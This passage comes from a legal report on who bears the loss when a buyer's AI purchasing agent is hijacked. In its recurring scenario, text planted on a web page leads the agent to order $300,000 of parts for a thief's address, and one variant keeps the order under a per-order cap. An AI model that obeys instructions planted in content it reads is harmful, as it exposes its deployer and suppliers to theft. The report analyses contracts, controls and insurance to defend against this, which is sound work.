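Next, suppose the signed permission contains no limit. Harbor has a stronger case than it had with the letter, especially if the format has a field for the maximum order and Northfield left it blank. The size of the order would be a much weaker warning, but the delivery address would still be unfamiliar, and the permission doesn't cover it. Northfield had a slight advantage on the original facts, but here the case is close to even. If the format also has a field for approved addresses and Northfield left that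 blank too, Harbor probably has the better argument.

A per-order limit still allows smaller thefts. The planted text could tell the agent to order $50,000 of parts for the thief's address. The order would pass the check and be only slightly larger than Northfield's previous record of $48,000. Harbor could cite a signed permission that covers the amount, so the order would probably bind Northfield, although Northfield could still use the address to argue otherwise. Six such orders would total $300,000, so the permission also needs a weekly or monthly ceiling. It should preferably include a list of approved addresses too.

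The table assumes, as before, that the police recover one fifth of the parts.

| Signed permission | What happens | Likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 limit, which Harbor checks | Harbor rejects the $300,000 order | None |
| $50,000 limit, which Harbor agreed to check but ignores | Harbor ships, and the order doesn't bind Northfield | Harbor: $168,000 |
| No limit | Harbor ships, and the case is close | Northfield: $240,000, or Harbor: $168,000 |
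| $50,000 limit, and the agent orders $50,000 of parts | Harbor ships, and the order probably binds Northfield | Northfield: $40,000 |
| $50,000 limit, but a Northfield manager approves the $300,000 order | Harbor ships, and the order binds Northfield | Northfield: $240,000 |

The last row assumes that the manager had authority to approve such a purchase. If so, Northfield would struggle to blame the agent, even if the manager clicked "approve" without reading. Requiring approval makes bad orders less likely, but it also makes it harder for the buyer to avoid liability for a bad order that is approved.

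### Costs and objections

#### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many approval requests stop reading them. NIST compares the problem to an attack in which criminals send a user one login prompt after another until the user accepts one. Users whose agents constantly ask for permission get used to clicking "allow", and the record of approval then proves very little about what they wanted.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, requires a person to approve every purchase. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear, because an agent that always needs approval is just "a faster checkout button". A company can avoid most of the fatigue caused by frequent requests if it requires approval only for unusual orders. At Northfield, a rule requiring approval for orders above $50,000 or to a new address would never have interrupted anyone before the thief's order. A manager who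 had never seen such a request would be more likely to read it.

#### Privacy

If every supplier checks an agent's tokens with the same identity provider, the provider can see which suppliers a company uses and how often. South and colleagues consider this a serious drawback of their design. Giving the company a different identifier for each supplier would help hide the pattern from the suppliers, but would add complexity. Alternatively, the agent can carry a credential and disclose from it only the facts that a sale requires. The supplier can verify the issuer's signature without involving the issuer in each sale.

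Disclosing a spending limit also carries a commercial risk, because a seller that sees a $50,000 limit knows how much it might persuade the agent to spend. Northfield can reduce this risk by disclosing only its general limit per order, not its budget for each part, but a court would then ignore the undisclosed budget when judging what Harbor could reasonably believe.

#### Small firms

A large supplier can support several systems, while a small one may not be able to afford even one. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single protocol to win, because there probably won't be one. If large buyers' agents deal only with suppliers that can verify mandates, small suppliers could lose business for reasons unrelated to their goods or honesty.

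Two developments may lower the cost. AP2 lets a merchant hand its checks to a payment processor, and *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) reports that the three payment companies are trying to make their systems work together. A small supplier can also keep confirming large orders by telephone.

#### Dependence on issuers

A credential is only as reliable as the organization that issued it. If an issuer accepts false documents, every supplier that trusts that issuer can mistake an impostor for a verified customer. An outage at the issuer may also force suppliers to choose between stopping sales and accepting tokens that they can't check for revocation.

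Issuers also gain power over who can trade. AP2 lets merchants accept signatures from a list of trusted agent providers, so a company whose provider isn't on the list may be unable to buy. In Europe, governments could reduce this dependence on private identity providers. McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that the FIDO Alliance and a European project called WE BUILD regard the EU's digital identity wallets as a foundation for trust in agents. Even with such wallets, whether Harbor could recover its loss from an issuer that had vouched for an impostor would depend largely on the issuer's terms.

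## Settle the allocation in advance by contract and insurance

Before either agent sent a message, Northfield and Harbor could have agreed who would bear the loss from a hijacked agent. Northfield was already writing to its suppliers about the agent and could have included a short contract.

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, is drafting clauses for this purpose with UNCITRAL. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions (B2B)* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms that two companies can put in a framework agreement, a contract that governs all their later orders, or that a trading platform can put in its terms for members. The text is a working draft dated May 28, 2026, and the institute has not adopted it. The terms let companies use rules like those in UNCITRAL's 2024 model law without waiting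 for a legislature to enact them.

### What the companies define first

The draft applies to "eligible" automated systems. The companies can list particular systems, set technical or functional requirements, or allow any suitable system.

A strict list of eligible systems can catch a company by surprise. If the contract lists version 4 of Northfield's purchasing agent and the vendor replaces it overnight with version 5, Northfield may now be using an ineligible system. Depending on the contract's wording, its orders then fall outside the contract, or Northfield is in breach, or it bears the effects of the orders and must also compensate Harbor for any resulting loss. An optional sentence would stop Northfield from arguing that an order was unexpected.

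The companies also define "unexpected outcome", because a company can sometimes disclaim responsibility for one. The draft has three definitions, each with a short name in the table.

| Definition | What counts as unexpected | The Northfield order |
|---|---|---|
| Contract test | An action outside the limits or purposes written in the contract | Unexpected if the contract caps orders at $50,000 or lists delivery addresses |
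| Expectation test | An action the parties could not reasonably expect, given the kind of system and its purposes | Open to argument |
| Settings test | An action that departs from limits or objectives the user set in accordance with the contract | Probably unexpected, since Northfield had set a $50,000 limit |

The settings test is risky for suppliers because Northfield's secret limit could release it from an order that looked normal. Under agency law, that limit doesn't affect what Harbor may reasonably believe. Harbor could argue that a limit was not set "in accordance with" the contract if the contract never mentions it. A supplier would do better to insist on the contract test, which lets it check each order against limits it can read.

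The contract test works only as well as the limits the contract sets. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that nobody can specify every contingency, so a buyer can always claim that some detail was unauthorized. A spending cap and a list of approved addresses would catch the thief's order, but not $45,000 of useless parts sent to the right plant.

#### The duty to set parameters

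An optional clause requires each company to make its system's settings match the limits in the contract, and to warrant that it has done so. Suppose the contract caps orders at $50,000. Northfield would say it complied because it had instructed its agent to follow that limit. Harbor would reply that an instruction doesn't really count as a setting if a web page can override it. The draft doesn't specify how robust the settings must be.

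If Harbor wins that argument, it can claim damages even if the order doesn't bind Northfield. With a working limit, Harbor would have received no order and kept its parts, so its damages should be its $168,000 loss, not the $300,000 price. The duty to set parameters can therefore make Northfield liable for a loss that another clause spares it, and the companies should decide whether they want that.

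### The Northfield order under attribution options A to D

The basic rule resembles article 7 of the 2024 model law: the company that uses an eligible system bears the legal effects of what it does. The draft then offers four ways to treat unexpected outcomes:

- **Option A** releases the company, which doesn't have to give notice.
- **Option B** lets the company object to an action it could not reasonably have expected. It must notify the other side promptly, and the two companies then review the action together.
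- **Option C** releases the company but requires it to give prompt notice that it doesn't wish to be bound. It may also accept the action by prompt notice.
- **Option D** releases the company only if it gives prompt notice. A company that is late or silent remains bound.

Suppose the two companies had chosen the contract test with a $50,000 cap. As before, the agent orders on day 1, the thief collects the parts on day 4, and a Northfield manager discovers the order on day 5. The table excludes defenses from ordinary law, such as mistake, which the model terms leave open, and any claim under the duty to set parameters. Its last column shows what happens if a court decides that the order was not an unexpected outcome.

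| Option | Northfield writes on day 5 and the notice counts as prompt | Notice is late or never comes | The order was not unexpected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harbor loses $168,000 | Harbor loses $168,000 | Northfield loses $240,000 |
| B | Northfield loses $240,000, unless Harbor agrees to release it | Northfield loses $240,000 | Northfield loses $240,000 |
| C | Harbor loses $168,000 | Unclear | Northfield loses $240,000 |
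| D | Harbor loses $168,000 | Northfield loses $240,000 | Northfield loses $240,000 |

Option B gives Northfield little more than a right to discuss the action with Harbor. According to the drafters' comment, the action stops binding Northfield only if Harbor agrees. Agreeing would turn Harbor's $90,000 gain into a $168,000 loss, so Harbor would probably refuse unless it badly wanted to keep the customer.

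Option C requires notice but specifies no consequence for failing to give it on time. A court could treat Northfield as bound. It could also reason that option D states that result explicitly while option C does not, and conclude that a late company under option C owes only the losses its delay caused the other side.

The word "promptly" will cause trouble under all three options that use it, because the draft doesn't set a deadline or say when time starts to run. Northfield gives notice as soon as its manager discovers the problem, but that is four days after the order, when the thief already has the parts, so whether the notice is late depends on the starting point. The companies could instead set a deadline of 24 hours from the order and have Harbor hold anything above the cap until the deadline passes. Northfield would then need someone to check unusual orders every day.

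None of the options depends on whether Harbor should have noticed that something was wrong, which is a condition of the optional article 8 in the 2024 model law. They also don't divide the loss, but the companies could add a sentence splitting the supplier's out-of-pocket loss equally, which would cost each of them $84,000 here.

### Where the draft leaves hijacking unclear

No definition of an unexpected outcome mentions outsiders. The drafters' comments refer to "third-party interference" once, in the broadest reading of the term. On the narrowest reading, an outcome is unexpected only if it results from the system's capacity to learn and not from a defect, failure or error. The drafters expect most unexpected actions to come from an exception inside the system, such as an unforeseen adaptation or corrupted data.

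Harbor could cite these comments to argue that the release is for software that goes wrong by itself. Northfield has the better argument under the contract test and the settings test, because both depend on what the agent did, regardless of the cause. The outcome under the expectation test is much less certain, because that test depends on the nature of the system, and current language models are by nature susceptible to planted instructions.

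If a thief steals the agent's credentials and writes the order himself, no eligible system has acted, so the attribution clause doesn't seem to apply and ordinary law would govern liability.

Two added sentences would remove most of this doubt, one stating whether an unexpected outcome includes an action caused by an outsider's instructions and the other covering stolen credentials. A supplier could reasonably agree to release a buyer whose agent was hijacked only if the buyer had enforced the agreed limits with software that the agent couldn't override.

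### The Legal Context Protocol

An agreed clause is of little use if the companies later disagree about which version applied. The nonprofit American Arbitration Association and the blockchain company Integra Ledger have developed a standard to prevent this. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explained in June 2026 that the buyer's agent downloads the terms before it commits and computes their digital fingerprint, a code that changes if anyone alters the file. The agent compares this with the fingerprint quoted for the deal. If it goes ahead, the fingerprint is recorded with the payment, and each side keeps a copy of the terms. Either side can later recompute the fingerprint from its copy to show which terms governed.

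At minimum, Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires a company to put one file at a fixed address on its website. The file's only required entry is a link to the company's terms. Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* describes how three further levels add evidence.

| Level | What it adds | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A link to the terms at a known address | Which version applied, and whether an agent's purchase counts as its company's acceptance |
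| 2 | A fingerprint of the terms, tied to the transaction | Whether the buyer expressly agreed |
| 3 | The buyer's digital signature on the fingerprint, with the time | Whether the agent had authority to sign |
| 4 | The chosen forum, jurisdiction and contacts for disputes | Whether a court will enforce those choices |

The American Arbitration Association acknowledges that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". Its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that the protocol doesn't solve model mistakes or problems of agent authority.

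This creates a circular problem for Northfield. Suppose Harbor's published terms make every order from a customer's agent binding on the customer, and the hijacked agent signs those terms when it orders. The signature proves that someone used the agent's key to sign the clause. But if the agent had no authority to place the order, it probably had no authority to accept a clause making the order binding. An arbitration clause has the same weakness, since US courts usually decide for themselves whether the parties ever agreed to arbitrate. People at both companies should therefore sign a contract in advance that allocates losses, and use the protocol to prove which version was in force.

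#### The buyer's own policy

Legal Context Protocol's *Buyer Policy* would have been more useful to Northfield. It advises buyers to write down the maximum amount, the acceptable jurisdictions and the deals that need human review. Separate software checks each deal against these rules before the agent can use its signing key. The software reads only structured entries, such as the amount, because an attacker could hide instructions in the prose of the terms. A $50,000 cap enforced this way would have stopped the order.

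A buyer that lets its agent sign without such a policy "has handed the service unilateral control over what the buyer commits to". The suggested triggers for human review include a first deal with a new counterparty but not a new delivery address, so Northfield would have to add a trigger for address changes. Most buyers will keep their policies private, so suppliers can argue that the buyer's agent had apparent authority.

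### What payment networks' rules cover

Card network rules can shift a loss even when the buyer and seller have not agreed on who bears it, but only if the payment goes through the network. Harbor sold on credit, so no card rules applied to the Northfield order.

Visa says its rules govern the financial institutions in its system. The rules affect a buyer or seller mainly through its contract with its bank or payment processor. According to FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, Visa's public rules have expressly covered agents since April 2026. They require identity verification to Visa's specifications and use of the payment token that Visa's system supplies. Mastercard still did not address agents in its public transaction rules and instead covered them through separate product programs.

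Neither network has settled who pays when an authorized agent buys the wrong thing. Suresh's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* gives the view from the payment processor Worldpay. If an agent authenticates properly with a correctly issued token, existing rules generally leave the risk of fraud with the card issuer. If the cardholder complains that the agent misunderstood or exceeded an instruction, current frameworks do not clearly assign liability.

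A purchase by a hijacked agent can look like either fraud or an authorized purchase that the buyer regrets. Suppose Northfield's agent had paid Harbor by corporate card. An outsider's fraud caused the purchase, but Northfield's own agent made it with the correct token. If the issuer bore the loss as fraud, Harbor would keep its $300,000 and Northfield would get its money back. If the issuer treated it as an authorized purchase that Northfield regretted, Northfield would have to argue with Harbor over whether the sale was valid. The card network's decision wouldn't settle that question either, because reversing a payment doesn't cancel a contract.

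There is also little evidence to draw on in such a dispute. TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* points out that the current process checks whether the cardholder authorized the transaction, but doesn't collect evidence of what the user asked for or how the agent interpreted it. Visa requires order confirmations to be kept for 120 days, but a confirmation of the thief's order would look ordinary.

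American Express has gone furthest in promising to cover agents' mistakes. PYMNTS's *American Express to Back Purchases Made by Customers’ AI Agents* reports that the company plans to protect eligible customers from charges caused by a registered agent's error. Suresh notes that this protects the cardholder but doesn't settle what losses the merchant bears. The final wording would determine whether an agent that obeyed a criminal has made an "error".

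x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, is at the other extreme. It lets agents pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value. FBT Gibbons warns that these payments settle instantly and that nobody has a right to reverse them. Some stablecoin issuers can freeze funds, but most do so only when a government or the police asks. This gives sellers more certainty, but a buyer whose agent has been hijacked can't reverse the payment, which would be its quickest remedy.

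### Vendors' terms, caps and indemnities

The losing company will next try to recover its loss from its suppliers, but their terms often prevent this. For example, Visa sells a product that lets companies set spending rules for their cards, and the product's terms exclude Visa's liability for "any failure of authorization controls to block or allow a card transaction". If Northfield had used the product to enforce its $50,000 limit and the control had failed, Northfield would have no claim against Visa where the law allows such an exclusion, even though it had taken the right precaution.

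According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT Wallet leave delivery and returns to merchants and preserve existing rights to dispute card payments. Wagman thinks these rights don't clearly determine who bears the loss when a purchase went through correctly but the agent's judgment was bad.

Business software contracts commonly cap the vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. If Northfield pays its agent's developer $2,000 a month, this cap limits its claim to $24,000, a tenth of its $240,000 loss. The contract may also exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. These terms don't limit Harbor's claims, because Harbor never agreed to them.

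An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's loss. Vendors often indemnify customers only against claims that the product infringes a copyright or patent, which wouldn't help here. Northfield should ask for an indemnity that expressly covers hijacking, includes sums Northfield owes under contracts as well as damages, and is either exempt from the cap or has a higher cap of its own. A vendor will probably agree only if Northfield uses the controls the vendor supplies.

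Harbor and Northfield could also agree that whichever of them skips an agreed check bears the loss. Wagman recalls that the card industry encouraged shops and banks to adopt chip cards in a similar way, by making whichever side had not adopted the chip bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. If Northfield had agreed to enforce its cap with ordinary software, and Harbor had agreed to telephone before shipping to a new address, both would have failed, so the clause also needs a rule for when both companies fail.

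### What insurance may pay

Wagman argues that once companies have allocated a risk, insurers can price it. Few existing policies were written with hijacked agents in mind, and several kinds might cover only part of the resulting losses.

General liability insurance mainly covers injuries and damage to property, so it usually doesn't cover losses from a bad order. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI that let insurers narrow even that cover. The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a broader exclusion for professional and management liability policies, aimed at claims arising from any use of AI. A company whose policy contains that wording may have no cover for its agent's conduct.

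Crime and cyber policies come closer to covering this kind of loss. Many cover "computer fraud", but US courts have disagreed about how directly the computer must cause the loss. In *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), the Second Circuit allowed a claim by a company whose staff had wired almost $4.8 million after receiving fake emails. In *Apache v. Great American* (2016), the Fifth Circuit rejected a claim over payments to a false supplier because the fraudulent email was merely incidental to the payments. Planted text that makes software place an order is a more direct use of a computer than the emails in either case. But Northfield's loss is a debt to Harbor, so its insurer could object that nobody took money or goods from Northfield.

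Harbor lost goods, but it handed them over voluntarily. Crime policies often exclude property that the owner was tricked into giving up, and extensions that restore this cover tend to have low limits. With an extension limited to $100,000, Harbor would still bear $68,000, plus any deductible.

Specialist policies are the best fit. Since 2025, for example, Armilla has offered cover backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. A buyer should check whether the policy counts a successful attack as poor performance.

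A contract can also reduce a company's insurance coverage. Many liability policies exclude liability that the policyholder took on by contract and would not otherwise have had. If Northfield agrees to bear every loss from a hijacking, its insurer may refuse to pay for those losses. Northfield should show the clause to its insurer before signing.

### Where advance agreements stop working

A contract between Northfield and Harbor doesn't bind anyone else. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner acknowledge that their attribution terms take effect only between the parties. If Northfield's agent hires Quill, the sourcing company, Quill can still enforce its own terms, and Harbor can still sue Quill.

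Agents can also transact when their companies have no framework agreement. A platform can supply shared terms by requiring every member to accept them when it joins, provided the terms let members enforce them against each other. In an open market, the only terms may be those the agents accepted during the sale, which again raises the question of whether the agents had authority to bind their companies.

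An indemnity is worth only as much as the developer can pay. One planted page can hijack many customers' agents in the same week. If the developer has promised to cover 100 customers and each loses $240,000, the claims total $24 million. If it has only $3 million, it can pay each customer $30,000. Northfield should ask for proof of the developer's insurance and check whether all its customers share one limit.

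### Clauses to check, in order

1. Who signed the contract, and does it prevail over any terms the agents accept later?
2. Which agents does it cover, and does it still cover them after a software update?
3. What are the limits per order and per week, and which delivery addresses may the agent use?
4. Must the buyer enforce those limits with software that planted text can't override?
5. Does the clause on unexpected actions cover instructions from an outsider, and is there a separate rule for stolen credentials?
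6. How many hours does a company have to reject an order, when does the time start, and what happens if it misses the deadline?
7. Which orders must the supplier confirm by telephone, using which number, and must it hold the goods until then?
8. If the order fails, does the buyer owe nothing, the supplier's cost or an agreed share, and what if both companies skipped a check?
9. May either agent bring in another company's agent, and who answers for it?
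10. Which logs must each company keep, for how long, and when must it hand them over?
11. Which law and forum apply, and does the chosen payment method allow reversals?
12. What do the developer's cap, exclusions and indemnity leave uncovered?
13. Does either company's insurance exclude AI, voluntary handovers or liability assumed by contract?

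## Compare the proposals for new liability rules

If the Northfield order doesn't bind Northfield, existing law probably leaves Harbor with most of the loss. Scholars and legislators have proposed rules that would change that result or make it easier to predict. This section compares them by who would pay, who would gain a reason to take care, what evidence a claim would need, and what would happen if the liable company couldn't pay.

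The answers can differ in the Quill variant, where the sourcing company's agent read the planted text and placed the order.

### Which company could have prevented the loss most cheaply

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) popularized the argument that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that could have prevented it at the lowest cost. If that party must pay for such losses, it will take any precaution that costs less than the losses it prevents. Courts in the hacked-email cases apply a similar idea when they ask which company was in the best position to stop the fraud.

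The argument doesn't single out either Northfield or Harbor. Suppose an attack like this one, in which parts that cost $168,000 disappear, has a 5% chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $8,400 a year. A hard spending limit costs Northfield $1,000 a year and stops nine attacks in ten. Calling Northfield about its unusual orders costs Harbor $250 a year and stops eight in ten. These figures are invented, and the table assumes that the two precautions fail independently.

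| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Remaining expected loss | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $8,400 | $8,400 |
| Harbor's calls only | $250 | $1,680 | $1,930 |
| Northfield's limit only | $1,000 | $840 | $1,840 |
| Both | $1,250 | $168 | $1,418 |

Harbor's precaution, making a call, is cheaper, but Northfield's, installing the limit, leads to a lower total cost, so either company is arguably the cheapest cost avoider. Total cost is lowest when both take their precautions. A rule that always charged the same company would give the other no financial reason to take its precaution. Dividing the loss by fault gives both companies a reason to act, but the court then has to find out what each one did, which takes records and legal fees.

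### A rule for chains that cross companies

Anita Srinivasan has proposed rules for tasks that pass between agents built by different companies. She argues that current law assumes one developer, one deployer and one user. California's AB 316, for example, bars defendants from blaming the AI, but it doesn't specify how a court should divide a loss among three developers whose agents worked together.

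Srinivasan asks policymakers for three things:

- a mandatory log at every handoff between agents, recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it;
- a standard form of identity that connects each agent to its developer;
- an explicit rule for dividing liability among developers when no person directly authorized the combination of agents.

She leaves the content of the liability rule open and names three candidates: joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, and a rebuttable presumption that primary responsibility lies with the developer of the orchestrating agent, which divides up the work and hands it out.

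In the Quill variant, that is Northfield's agent. Suppose Harbor proves $168,000 in damages and was not careless. Suppose also that the court assigns 30% of the fault to the developer of Northfield's agent, which could hire anyone, and 70% to the developer of Quill's agent, which obeyed the planted text. The table treats "primary responsibility" as responsibility for the whole sum.

| Rule | Developer of Northfield's agent | Developer of Quill's agent | If Quill's developer can't pay |
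|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $50,400 after the two settle up | $117,600 after the two settle up | Northfield's developer pays $168,000 |
| Proportional fault | $50,400 | $117,600 | Harbor goes without $117,600 |
| Presumption, not rebutted | $168,000 | Nothing to Harbor | Northfield's developer pays $168,000 |

The presumption makes more sense as a penalty for missing records than as a judgment about fault. The developer of Northfield's agent didn't choose Quill and couldn't secure Quill's software, though it did decide whether its agent could hire strangers. It could also defend itself with the handoff log, which would show a request for $40,000 going to Quill and an order for $300,000 coming out.

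A bigger weakness is that the proposed rule divides losses only among developers. Northfield decided how much its agent could spend, and Quill decided what its agent could read. If neither paid anything, the developers would pay for losses caused by settings their customers chose, so a legislature should make deployers share the losses too.

The rule would probably change little in the original Northfield order, because Northfield's agent bought from Harbor's agent and didn't delegate work to it. The logging requirement could also miss the most important evidence, the planted text, because Northfield's agent read it on a web page, and reading a page is not a handoff between agents. Srinivasan points to the OpenTelemetry project, whose logging conventions also cover agents' tool calls. A mandate modeled on those conventions could require a copy of what each tool returned, including the page.

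### Strict liability for deployers

Blycha and colleagues call it a "live legal question" whether deployers should be strictly liable for harm their agents cause, however careful the deployers were. The same question applies to whoever is responsible for an agent that coordinates a swarm of others.

Strict liability might change the outcome of the Northfield order less than expected, because Northfield was careless anyway. Harbor's main obstacles are the duty of care and its own failure to call. A statute that covered financial loss would remove the first. If it also disregarded Harbor's carelessness, Northfield would pay $168,000. If the court still reduced the damages by 60% for Harbor's share of the fault, Northfield would pay $67,200, the same as in the earlier fault-based calculation.

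Strict liability would matter more to a deployer whose agent was hijacked even though the deployer had enforced a hard limit and a list of approved addresses. It would owe nothing in negligence but would have to pay under strict liability. It might then use agents less, or only for small orders, whereas negligence law gives it no reason to cut back once it has taken reasonable care.

In the Quill variant, Quill would pay, since it deployed the agent that followed the outsider's instructions. If the statute also covered the company behind the coordinating agent, Harbor could claim from Northfield too. That would help Harbor if Quill were insolvent, but Quill would have less reason to improve its defenses unless Northfield could recover its payment from Quill.

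Under strict liability, Harbor would no longer have to prove carelessness, but it would still have to prove which agent caused the loss. Blycha and colleagues doubt that ordinary legal processes can trace the responsible company without better technical records. They also warn that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. A supporter could reply that a high insurance premium usefully shows how risky an agent is. But a premium shows this only if insurers have enough data to set a sensible price, and cover for hijacked agents is still new and patchy.

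### Legal personality with assets

A strict liability rule does little for Harbor if the liable company is bankrupt. One proposal would make AI agents legal entities with their own money, which creditors could claim. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats personhood as a flexible bundle of rights and duties, some of which a legislature could give an AI so that people dealing with it have an entity they can sanction.

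#### Delaware's draft

Delaware's proposal is the most detailed. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), which would have a single owner and an AI agent as its manager. At first, companies could form one only as part of a supervised test. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that an AIC could do anything a company can do, including sign contracts and defend lawsuits.

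The draft would answer several questions courts now struggle with. It would make the AI manager a legal agent of the AIC, contrary to the *Restatement*'s general position on software. A court would presume that the manager intended its acts and their reasonably foreseeable consequences, and that both the manager and the AIC know any fact the manager holds or can derive from its training. If Northfield bought through an AIC, it would struggle to argue that nobody intended the order. If Harbor sold through one, a court would start by presuming that Harbor's AIC knew the delivery address was new.

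The owner must keep the AIC adequately capitalized. Among other things, the AIC's assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum that the Secretary of State sets, and it must hold at least that minimum in cash or similar assets. If the AIC was adequately capitalized when it acted, the owner is not liable merely because the AIC was the owner's instrument or agent. The owner remains liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or willfully break the law, and for business that the owner should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose.

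Suppose the minimum is $100,000 and Northfield's AIC has $150,000 in cash and no debts. The AIC places the order with Harbor and is bound by it, so it now owes $300,000. Its assets total $210,000, counting the recovered parts at $60,000. If Northfield could abandon the AIC, Harbor would be at least $90,000 short.

But the draft also requires the owner to add capital whenever the AIC needs it, and lets creditors enforce that duty. Read literally, this would require Northfield to add more than $190,000, enough to cover Harbor's claim. Another section, however, protects the owner from liability "by way of contribution" for the AIC's debts. The drafters should specify which provision prevails, because that determines whether an AIC limits its owner's losses. Jenkins (2026) notes that Ann Lipton, on *The Business Law Prof Blog*, also questions whether the AIC would provide the protection its drafters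 intend. Jenkins also has a more basic objection, that he doesn't see why anyone would want to shield the owners of such a company.

In the Quill variant, an AIC in Quill's place would at least have had some capital. It would also have had to disclose its owner's protection to Harbor before dealing with it, so Harbor could have asked for payment in advance. The evidence should be better too, since the manager must keep a signed record of each of its actions.

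Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reports that the proposal was still a draft on November 19, 2026, and that nobody had introduced it in the legislature. Jenkins expects it to be introduced in 2027. Quinn notes that many records companies submit to regulators would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, so a supplier might not learn that an AIC had caused earlier losses. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan on October 26.

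#### Argentina and the A-corp

In May 2026, Argentina's government sent its congress a bill that would allow companies run by AI agents, with or without human shareholders. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) explains that even the most autonomous version needs a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation. That liability may do little for creditors whose claims come from an order placed a year later. Senators revived the bill in committee in August (Ybarra, *Senado*, 2026).

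The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that nobody can send an AI to prison, so removing accountable people from a company's decisions leaves a gap in liability. President Javier Milei replied in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Office of the President of Argentina, 2026) that greater risk strengthens the case for legal personality, because claimants then have a greater need for identifiable assets. If an AI cheated him, he would rather have a claim against its assets than no protection at all.

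Milei's reply is sound only if the alternative is an agent with nobody to sue. Harbor can already sue Northfield, a manufacturer with a factory. If Northfield moved its purchasing into a separate AI company with $150,000, limited liability could leave Harbor worse off. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) also raise the concern that companies could escape liability by offloading it to an agent.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) defends limited liability for a similar body, the "A-corp". Its owners would risk only what they had invested, though existing doctrines could sometimes make them pay more. Limited liability would also encourage people to register their agents instead of releasing them anonymously. The position is open to revision if experience shows that owners should bear more. This defense is reasonable for agents that would otherwise be untraceable, but not for agents like Northfield's.

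#### Rajagopalan's reply

Shruti Rajagopalan of George Mason University's Mercatus Center thinks legal personality is neither necessary nor sufficient. According to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*, the law has recognized nonhuman persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but they all acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent given only legal status would have no such representative, no assets and no mechanism for stopping it. Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents* quotes her as saying that AI "can act intelligently, but only humans respond to the incentives the law creates".

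Delaware's drafters could answer that an AIC has more than legal status, since it also has capital, a human contact and a state official who can order it dissolved. This meets much of Rajagopalan's objection, but a legislature could require capital and reachable people without making the agent a manager.

Rajagopalan divides agents into those that one firm builds and deploys, those whose developer and deployer are separate but known, and those with neither. Existing doctrines all fail for the last group because nobody can bear responsibility. Northfield and Quill belong to the first two groups, so for them the harder problems are proof and payment. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* would deny legal personality to every AI system.

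### Registration and financial guarantees

Rajagopalan's alternative borrows from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and trucking companies. It has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability and suspension. In the Northfield order, these layers would make it easier to find the responsible company, obtain its records and collect a judgment, but they wouldn't determine whether Northfield or Harbor should be held liable.

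*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes three tiers of registration. The basic tier gives an agent a unique identifier. The standard tier adds legal protections, including limited liability, to encourage companies to join. The full tier requires a surety bond (a guarantor's promise to pay if the company doesn't) and a dispute-resolution contract that both people and software can read. Courts could still disregard limited liability in cases of abuse.

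A bond would help most in the Quill variant. If the order doesn't bind Northfield, and Quill owes Harbor damages but is insolvent, Harbor is left with its $168,000 loss. A $100,000 bond would reduce that loss to $68,000. The guarantor could then claim the $100,000 from Quill, so it would have a reason to inspect Quill's controls before issuing the bond.

Werbach would hold the bond in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that pays out when certain conditions are met. The program could release the money quickly once an arbitrator or court had decided whether Harbor should have telephoned first, but it couldn't make that decision itself.

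Bonds cost money, and a small company might not find a guarantor. Werbach's tiers would partly solve this, because an agent that only compares prices wouldn't need a bond. The bond's limit is a harder problem. If one planted page hijacked Quill's agent in twenty sales, and all twenty suppliers had claims as large as Harbor's, a $100,000 bond would pay each $5,000.

Hadfield and colleagues propose a lighter system that needs no new legislation. Each agent would carry an identifier, like a license plate, that a private registry would link to a responsible person or company. Depending on the size of the deal, a counterparty could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists or ask for more information. The registry could record what the agent is authorized to do and the name of its principal. In the original dispute, Harbor already knew Northfield, so the name would not have been new information,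 but a registered $50,000 limit would have been. In the Quill variant, the registry could have shown that Quill was buying for someone else.

#### Bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, on July 21, 2026. Under the bill, providers of AI agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission and owe users duties that a contract can't waive (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Biometric Update reported that, under the discussion draft, independent certification would create a rebuttable presumption that a provider complied with its core duties.

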